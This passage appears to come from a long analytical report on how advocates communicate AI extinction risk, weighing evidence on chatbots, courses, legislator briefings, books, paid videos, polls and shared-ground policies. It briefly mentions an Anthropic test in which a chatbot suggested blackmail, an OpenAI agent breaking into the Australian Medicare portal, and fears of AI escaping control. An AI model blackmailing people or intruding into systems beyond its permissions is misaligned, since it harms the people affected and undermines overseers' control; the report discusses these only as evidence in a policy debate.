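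A chatbot can refute a false claim about a photograph of the Moon landings, but nobody has the facts that would settle whether people will keep control of superintelligence. Someone who changes their mind about extinction risk after talking to a chatbot may have heard a better argument or just met a more fluent opponent. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a study of political messages which suggests that interactive debate might not have the advantage over other messages that campaigners expect.

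One campaigner has built a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous. In the comments under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, its developer explains that users rate its answers on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". The developer admits that people who leave a rating may not be typical, and that some of the zeros come from people who were convinced before they started. The ratings therefore cannot measure how often the chatbot changes minds. A trial could randomly assign people to this chatbot, one arguing the sceptics' case, or one explaining both cases, and then question them a month later.

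### Courses and demonstrations

A several-week course has more time than an article to explain objections as well as the argument. Two non-profits teach people about AI in different ways: BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety for students and professionals, and CivAI shows officials what AI can do. Organisers can count how many people finish a course and how many later take jobs in the field. But people who sign up are already interested, and some would have taken those jobs anyway. Organisers of a popular course could estimate its effect by choosing among equally qualified applicants by lottery and comparing those admitted with those turned away a year later.

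Meetings with officials, such as ControlAI's briefings for British legislators, raise the same problem. Many legislators publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, and because that is an action, it is more informative than a questionnaire answer. But legislators who agree to a meeting may already be more sympathetic, and those who sign may not have understood the opposing case. Comparing legislators whom ControlAI happened to approach early with similar ones it approached later would better show what the briefings achieved.

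### Belief, salience, understanding and action

The studies have mostly measured belief. A person may come to believe that a danger is greater without thinking about it again, understanding why others doubt it, or doing anything about it.

| Study | Design | What it measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shermohammed and Gates | Interviews, no control | Self-reported effect on beliefs and work | After 5 to 6 months |
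| Field | Randomised, with a baseline text | Agreement with nine statements | Same survey |
| Gates and Burns | Ratings of texts | Liking, agreement, how informative | Same survey |
| Georgiadis | Before and after, no control | Estimated risk, naming AI as a cause | Same survey |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after, no control | The same, plus concern | Same survey |
| AI Impacts | Before and after, with a control argument | Estimated risk, how compelling | Same survey |
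| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, no control | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | Same evening |
| Johanna | Randomised, with a control group | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Same survey |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Forced choice between messages | Preference | Same survey |
| Engagious | Focus groups | Reactions to scripts | Same session |

None of these studies properly measured salience, which would require asking people what was on their minds well after they read the article or heard the talk. Georgiadis cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to last, but did not test this for AI.

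There is almost as little evidence on whether people act differently. The best figure, that 15 percent of Gates's researchers did something new at work, is self-reported. Engagious found that participants backed six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a campaign could win support for rules without changing anyone's view of extinction.

Researchers have paid the least attention to understanding. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, but the popularity of the argument about music suggests that asking isn't enough. The adversarial collaboration between forecasters tested understanding much better by asking each side to summarise the other's best arguments. The same test would work for the audience of a talk. At Harvard, for example, it could have shown whether the newcomers who raised their estimates could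 explain the counterarguments Kestin had put to Soares.

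## The strategy of warning plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and, less consistently, the Future of Life Institute think people should be told directly that AI could kill everyone. They have issued such warnings without waiting for better evidence on whether warnings help people understand the dispute. We know a good deal about how many people the warnings have reached, but much less about what those people learned or what governments did as a result.

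### The case for saying it outright

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and it gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, only the full message could motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt, since ordinary bargaining would weaken strong laws into ineffective compromises.

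The first reason should matter somewhat even to sceptics. If experts are more frightened than they admit, the public misunderstands expert opinion, whether or not the experts are right about AI. The evidence that experts understate their fear is mostly testimony, such as Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people at AI companies hide their fears from the press.

The second reason has less support. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame, so people who treat the danger as obvious and serious are taken more seriously. This is plausible, but it is based on his experience rather than an experiment, and a confident manner can make false claims more persuasive too. Treating a belief as obvious can also backfire with people who don't find it obvious.

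MIRI's third reason depends on the strong claim that legislators will pass and enforce adequate laws if and only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. The "only if" is doubtful, because Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence while talking mostly about disasters far short of extinction. But a law based on other fears might not survive if those fears faded, and a worldwide halt would cost much more than most safety rules.

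People can also speak plainly without all giving the same warning. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence soon, Scott Alexander puts the risk at between one in five and one in three, and the typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 said 5 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 5 percent would be less honest if they repeated MIRI's message, even though they would sound blunter.

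### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis, on 16 September 2025. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, it reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. A commenter there noticed how few Amazon reviews the book had and wondered what the ranking meant. The list ranks books by their sales against competitors in one week, so we can't infer from it how many people bought or finished the book. According to the publisher's description, the New Yorker and the Guardian put it among their best books of 2025.

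The endorsements are more informative about MIRI's first reason. The post *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists scientists and academics who praised the book before publication. Its writer had assumed that far more people found the danger credible than would publicly support such a blunt title, but came to think the gap was smaller than it had seemed. At least some of the people who had been silent about extinction may simply not have been asked.

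Reviewers who take the risk seriously disagreed about the book. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he once asked MIRI, as a grantmaker, what it had that better-connected groups lacked. MIRI answered "moral clarity". He admires that quality but counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused. Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, found the book more up to date and accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Gary Marcus found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. These complaints matter because the strategy relies on legislators understanding the reasons for a halt, and a muddled argument can sell well but leave readers unable to defend it.

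The book's effect on its readers is largely unknown. The closest evidence is the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, but that survey didn't test what anyone had understood.

### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as they had the 2023 statement on extinction. So did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not. The institute also let the public sign, and the total later passed 136,000.

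The 2023 signatories had agreed only that extinction deserved attention, whereas these signatories asked governments for something specific. But their reasons are less clear, because the preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security before extinction. A signatory might fear unemployment or the power of a few companies and doubt that machines will kill anyone. By MIRI's standard this was a softened warning, which may partly explain why people as politically distant as Bannon and Rice could sign it.

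The number of signatures is also weak evidence of public opinion, since people who disagreed had nothing to sign. Within a year, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have encouraged them, but so may the incidents of summer 2026.

### Briefing British legislators

The best record of what happens when campaigners raise extinction face to face comes from ControlAI, whose staff brief legislators one at a time and ask them to support a short public statement. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staffers and MPs who saw a draft of the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 legislators had signed. This is good evidence that the staffers and MPs were too timid, though a milder statement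 might have got even more signatures.

About one in three of the legislators whom García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 signed. A year later, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* put the rate at about 48.5 percent, and ControlAI had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. Progress was slow up to about ten supporters and steady up to 40 or 50, then sped up because supporters introduced their colleagues and signing felt less risky. Some later signatories may therefore have been following people they trusted more than judging the argument, which is normal for busy legislators but poor evidence that they understood it.

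A legislator could sign the statement in good faith while thinking extinction from AI very unlikely. The first line mentions extinction only to report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of it a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The signatories themselves declare that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

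García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One legislator was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. Many had assumed that if an AI system deceived people, an engineer must have programmed it to. A legislator's party made surprisingly little difference to how a meeting went. Their background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems that countries have to solve together.

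*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises campaigners not to open with a bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because they lack the authority to make it convincing. It recommends showing legislators the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, then explaining why those people are worried. When legislators object that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment, campaigners can point to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out.

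This advice is sensible for getting a hearing, but it is in tension with MIRI's hope that legislators will "actually get it". A legislator persuaded by the names may waver on learning that Yann LeCun, who is equally eminent, thinks they are wrong. García Martínez wants legislators to be able to explain the issue in their own words, which is a better goal than a signature. However, the published results are counts of signatures, debates and speeches, which don't show whether signatories can explain either side.

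The post by lgonza compares the campaign with other British campaigns. Its writers disclose that their group works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded it. They judge the campaign's recruitment to be the fastest in their sample, or close to it. The monthly rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 national and devolved legislators | 16 months | 7.8 |
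| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

The comparison slightly favours ControlAI. It counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the rate to about 6 a month. Only about 46 of the 125 were MPs, so the People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs in less time. But ControlAI had only about three people working on this and no contacts in Parliament when it started, and far fewer people had heard of superintelligence than of the European Union. Supporters of the Big Ask signed a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little.

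Meetings seem to have worked far better than emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent legislators over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with perhaps five to ten signatures. ControlAI had briefed 279 legislators across several countries by March 2026 (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*), and its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

British policy has changed much less. The briefings led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed giving ministers power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Alex Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says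 no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. So ControlAI has persuaded many legislators to take a public position, and some to support a ban, but it has not yet persuaded the government, which controls what becomes law.

### AI 2027 and *The AI Doc*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI companies might automate their own research, with two possible endings. In one, developers slow down and keep control, while in the other they race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

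A story can show how one step might lead to another, which a probability cannot. It can also reach a wide audience. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario AI 2027, and the YouTube channel AI in Context turned it into a video. But the Trump administration continued to oppose most AI regulation, so the fact that Vance read the scenario is evidence of its reach, not its influence.

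*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached people who don't read forecasts. By April its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how many people saw the film or whether it helped them understand why experts disagree. The film's subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, suggests a more mixed message than MIRI's.

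### Paying for attention

Campaigners have increasingly paid popular video makers instead of building their own audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month.

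In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch tried to estimate what such money buys. They multiply a video's views by its length and by the share people watch, which they assume is 33 percent where they had no data from the creator. They weight the result by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how close that message is to the one the evaluator wants to spread. They then divide by the cost, including the makers' time.

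Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 300,000 views. If viewers watch a third of it on average, it gets 100 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. The table shows Chen and Abramovitch's estimates and one from Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, which advertises a training programme.

| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, after weighting | 150 to 300 |
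| AI safety video, in Mox's estimate | 120 |
| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 10 |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8, or 24 after weighting |

Good channels probably beat advertising, but by how much depends heavily on the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, had drawn about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 because many people in the field credit him with influencing their careers, and that weight alone raises the figure to about 380.

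The data were also unreliable. A creator whose work they had rated at 18 weighted minutes per dollar replied that they had undercounted his viewing time tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that the correct figure was 389. He had an obvious interest in a better score, but he also pointed out errors that favoured others. For instance, people watched only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, not 33, and part of the audience for some podcasts had come from paid advertising.

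Even with perfect data, minutes watched would be a poor measure of understanding, which matters most here. The post *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that they are also the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. The third weight can even penalise balance, because a campaigner who mainly wants to spread alarm would score a balanced video below a one-sided one.

Competition for views also discourages the honesty that is supposed to justify plain warnings. MIRI wants writers who restrict themselves to valid arguments. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, made a video that failed when its title mentioned an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title did not learn how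 artificial the test was.

People can also present a paid message without being convinced of it. Hank Green's science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, though he says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed critics of AI hype and one of the book's authors, which may have served his viewers better than a stricter campaigner would have.

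### Why one warning spread

Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 reached more people than any of these campaigns. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations and suggests that plain wording was not the main reason for its reach. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly the audience, which had turned against data centres earlier in the year. Evan Hubinger's public agreement must also have helped.

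Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right.

A warning can also lose its qualifications when others repeat it. Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent for extinction was a personal estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that researchers may use such a figure as shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker admit to a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for Sanders and Casar's bill, attributed Hubinger's estimate to "top AI scientists" in general. Some scientists do give figures that high, but readers wouldn't learn from the petition that the 2023 survey's median was lower.

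### When a forecast fails

Critics warn that predicting catastrophe by a specific date will discredit the cause when the date passes. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fear of AI with a list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world, mostly religious. All of them failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to read the list. The list is better evidence that people are prone to making such predictions, which is a reason to examine the argument about AI carefully.

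*AI 2027* is open to this objection because of its title. Pinker pointed out in November 2026 that 2027 was six weeks away. He fairly reported that its authors had called 2027 their single most likely year, and that their median dates were later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If its authors gave superintelligence a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, they thought it would probably not arrive by then.

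A miss should therefore change minds only a little. If a reader finds that view and a sceptic's equally credible, and the sceptic gives superintelligence by the end of 2027 a 1 percent chance, its failure to arrive by then should lower the reader's confidence in that view from 50 to about 43 percent. Many people will remember only the title, though, and may dismiss the whole subject. Nobody can yet say how many, so the damage is a conjecture. MIRI's slogan avoids the problem because "if anyone builds it" gives a condition and no date, but this also makes it harder to test.

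### Fatalism and hostility

A reporter for Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's post left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", though this is one journalist's impression. Johanna's experiment, described earlier, found that a frightening article slightly raised people's stated intention to read or talk about the subject, which is evidence against the idea that such warnings cause general despair. However, the experiment measured intentions immediately after a single article, and people who read such warnings every week might react differently.

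The briefings support a narrower version of the worry. One legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Others thought that a state unable to remove suicide videos from the internet had no hope of controlling superintelligence. García Martínez now mentions practical steps much earlier in each meeting. Such steps are easier to suggest to legislators, who can table a question or sponsor a bill, than to someone watching a video.

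Alarm may also lead to violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric. The reported link doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and MIRI's strategy is to persuade governments. Still, when a message reaches millions of people, even one person who misreads it could turn violent, so campaigners can't dismiss the risk by pointing to the average reader. Keeping quiet about a danger they believe in would also have drawbacks, but they can say clearly and often that violence is wrong and would not stop anyone from building AI.

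### Partisanship

In the United States some of the backlash is already partisan. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to Fortune (2025). Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies use the same label. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI and civil rights, thinks the money going to both camps has polarised the field, with some policymakers embracing AI safety and the administration pushing back against it.

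The public has divided too. American liberals have grown more worried about extinction since 2023, while conservatives have not. This is evidence that the subject is becoming more partisan, but not that plain warnings are the cause. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both responded to Coxon's post with alarm, and in Britain ControlAI has found supporters in every major party. It calls its American work "strictly non-partisan". One of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, a network of environmentally minded Conservative MPs, shows why that matters, because it shrank sharply when the party lost the 2024 election.

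### Speeding up the race

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that it could overpower a government's enemies. An official who believes superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but doubts that it would be impossible to control, has a reason to build it first. Trump's line that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" fits this reasoning, though he could have got the idea from AI companies' promises. Fear that others would build AI carelessly also helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

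MIRI can reply that this is an argument for being blunter, because "powerful but risky" describes a prize worth taking risks for, while "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves no prize. That reply works only for people who believe the whole message. Campaigners can't stop others from accepting that AI will be powerful while rejecting the claim that it will kill everyone.

The evidence on this objection is the weakest of all, because nobody has observed what officials would have done without the warnings. Researchers could at least test the mechanism by showing some national security officials a warning that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and others a neutral account of its powers. They could then ask each group whether it would rather fund a faster national programme or an international halt with inspections.

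## The strategy of building on shared concerns

Campaigners who warn plainly that AI could kill everyone must convince people of a long argument before those people will support a law. Other advocates start with harms people can already see, such as hacking or a faulty medical tool, and look for measures that sceptics would also support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, which left people's anxiety and anger without a good political outlet.

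### A wider meaning of safety

One way to build such a coalition is to broaden what "AI safety" means. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying the term to existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject predictions of such risk to resist safety measures.

"AI Safety for Everyone" reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a system fails because its data contain errors. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included a few papers on existential risk. The review concludes that AI safety grew out of older work on making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

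Their method made that conclusion likely. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a method for coping with mislabelled pictures could count as safety research. They also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, as they acknowledge, and the search ended in November 2023. The review does show that sceptics can value a great deal of safety work, but it provides little evidence about how much attention existential risk deserves, and it didn't test whether the three drawbacks are real.

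In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press), Kasirzadeh adds that talk of extinction can make practical lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction. That may be true of some, but more than 100 British legislators signed a statement that mentions extinction. Kasirzadeh would keep "low-probability catastrophes on the radar" while putting more emphasis on risks we can already measure. Many people worried about existential risk could accept that division of effort but not the phrase "low-probability", because that would mean agreeing with the sceptics on the main question.

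### Policies that make sense either way

People can also leave open whether AI poses an existential risk and look for policies that make sense either way. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but says that work on tangible problems would also reduce that risk, without anyone having to make it a global priority.

The most detailed agreement of this kind is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which three authors of *AI 2027* wrote in November 2025 with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. They agreed that

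- AI developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training;
- whistleblowers and outside researchers need better protection;
- governments need staff who can follow what the industry is doing;
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions; and
- people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

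Narayanan and Kapoor accept the last point, which is striking because they are among the best-known critics of the case for existential risk. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, but they disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens when AI far surpasses people. *AI 2027* predicts that other means of control will fail at that point, so it treats solving alignment as essential.

It is easier to agree that AI should not control critical systems than to keep it out of them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

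Liability is another possible shared concern. Two thirds of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. The British parliamentary report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) takes a similar view without relying on extinction risk. It objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and cites harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the unfair profiling of prisoners. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also put accountability first, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. But liability offers less to people worried about extinction than to sceptics, because nobody would be alive to enforce it after an extinction.

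### One policy that both accept and one that divides them

After an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, the company took twelve weeks to tell the government. A law could require companies to report serious incidents within days, and require independent testing of powerful AI systems. A sceptic about existential risk might support such a law to protect medical records, and someone worried about that risk might support it because small incidents could give warning of larger ones.

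Whether a person should accept a policy depends on five things: its everyday benefits B, its cost C, the chance p of a catastrophe, the share r of that chance which the policy removes, and the harm L that a catastrophe would do. The policy's net value is

B + p × r × L − C

The table compares the reporting law with a halt to developing the most advanced AI. All the numbers are invented, and a catastrophe counts as 10,000 points of harm.

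| | Testing and reporting | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday benefits | 12 | 20 |
| Cost | 10 | 500 |
| Share of catastrophe risk removed | 5% | 50% |
| Net value to a person at 0.1% | +2.5 | −475 |
| Net value to a person at 20% | +102 | +520 |

The everyday benefits of the reporting law exceed its cost even if the risk of catastrophe is zero. The sceptic accepts the law almost entirely for those benefits and the worried person mostly because of the catastrophe, so neither has to persuade the other of anything. The everyday benefits of a halt are far smaller than its cost, so that decision depends on p, the risk of catastrophe. On these numbers, a halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 9.6 percent, so someone who gave the 5 percent typical of AI researchers in 2023 would reject it too.

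Other disagreements could change the result. If the sceptic thought extinction a hundred times worse, perhaps because it would prevent many future lives, the benefits of the halt would slightly exceed its cost even with the risk at 0.1 percent. If the worried person expected other countries to carry on, so that the halt removed only 5 percent of the risk, its benefits would fall far short of its cost even with the risk at 20 percent. The sceptic would also drop the reporting law if its everyday benefits were smaller than its cost.

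A reporting law would also give both sides evidence about how AI systems behave, some of which might be relevant to their dispute. They would probably learn much less from a liability payment or a stronger hospital firewall.

### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's main proposal is resilience, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and announced a research organisation, STABL, that will study how to improve it.

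Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against cyberattacks by using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and by paying outside experts who report flaws. To defend against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help. All of these measures would be useful even against attackers who didn't use AI.

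Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on history. When self-copying programs began to spread across the early internet, engineers wrote safer software and fixed faults faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and defenders have made good use of them even though attackers could download them too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

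They oppose strict controls on who may have powerful AI, because openly available models are only months behind the best. Controls would therefore delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, unless they became ever more intrusive. They say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require.

This is a strong argument about abilities that AI already has. It is weaker as an argument against a halt, because if nobody builds a superintelligence, others will have nothing to copy a few months later. A halt could still fail if one country secretly continued development. Resilience also shifts much of the work from AI companies to hospitals, schools and taxpayers, which is hard to reconcile with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' principle that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so.

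People who fear losing control of AI can support resilience too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends it and counts "loss of control to AI decision-makers" among the risks. A hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is safer whether a criminal or a runaway AI attacks it. The two sides dispute how much such preparations would help against an AI that could plan around them.

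### How much common ground there is

The public strongly supports some regulation. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed this. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails.

Many of these people are not worried about extinction. In the same survey, 25 percent of respondents were not concerned about a threat to human survival, and only 14 percent did not support independent standards. So at least 11 percent of respondents were unconcerned but supported the standards. That is 44 percent of the unconcerned group, and the true share is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who did not support the standards was also unconcerned.

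More drastic proposals get less support. When Americans were offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Even if everyone who chose a halt was worried about human survival, only about two fifths of Americans with that worry chose a halt.

A legislator couldn't draft a law from these answers alone. "Independent safety standards" might cover leaked personal data, dangerous medical advice or attempts to escape control, and people who support the phrase may disagree about each of these. Public support for guardrails may not decide elections either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 percent preferred candidates who favoured stricter guardrails, but in The Argument's survey only 6 percent of voters put AI among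 their top two issues. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

AI researchers also share some common ground. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and these must have included at least 46 percent of those who thought such risks overstated. But respondents could agree with this without supporting any particular policy.

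### Asking the public

So far, experts and campaigners have chosen the proposals, and the public has only been able to accept or reject them. O'Donovan and colleagues want a dialogue between researchers and the public. They found that the two groups broadly agree about which harms matter most, and they worry that a debate dominated by a few powerful voices discourages everyone else from taking part. Few researchers seem to share that worry, since only 0.1 percent of their answers about what worried them most mentioned a lack of public involvement.

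O'Donovan and colleagues also say that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". If organisers applied this to the dialogue, they would settle part of the dispute before it began. Members of the public who want to discuss extinction should be able to.

A citizens' assembly is a more structured way to do this. Organisers usually choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question over several days and make recommendations. This format suits the dispute over extinction because members hear both sides, whereas hardly any of the studies of persuasion presented both.

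In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a worldwide assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, that could slow the development of the most powerful systems. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Independence would make an assembly harder for companies or governments to control, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions and might ignore them.

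California has tried something looser. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes Engaged California, an online programme that the state opened to every resident in May 2026. By October, three themes had drawn the most support:

- holding AI companies accountable for harm;
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources; and
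- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

Individual participants suggested testing models for bias before release and making companies "open up their black box".

The governor's office says the results will help guide policy, so it is too early to say whether they have changed anything. Anyone could join, so the participants may have cared about AI more than most Californians do, and the results cannot show what a representative group would recommend after hearing both sides. Still, extinction was not among the leading themes, even though the September warnings came before the report. This fits the polls, in which people worry about extinction but give priority to other things.

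### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, some of the fiercest opponents in the dispute jointly signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company".

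The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition". They include Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who have warned of extinction, as well as Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and Émile Torres, who have criticised such warnings in very different ways. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the 2023 survey of AI researchers, also signed. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) also names Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster.

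This was possible because the statement presents the danger of losing control as Anthropic's own warning, so signatories did not have to believe it. Soares could sign because he thinks nobody should build such systems, and Pinker because he dislikes a company profiting from fears he finds exaggerated. An accelerationist could sign because the text accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". These are guesses from their known views, since the statement doesn't give individual reasons.

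The statement also proposes no law or safety measure. It shows that people who disagree about extinction can distrust the same company, but the joint essay in Asterisk is much stronger evidence that they could agree on a policy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The share sale went ahead and raised over $81 billion, a record.

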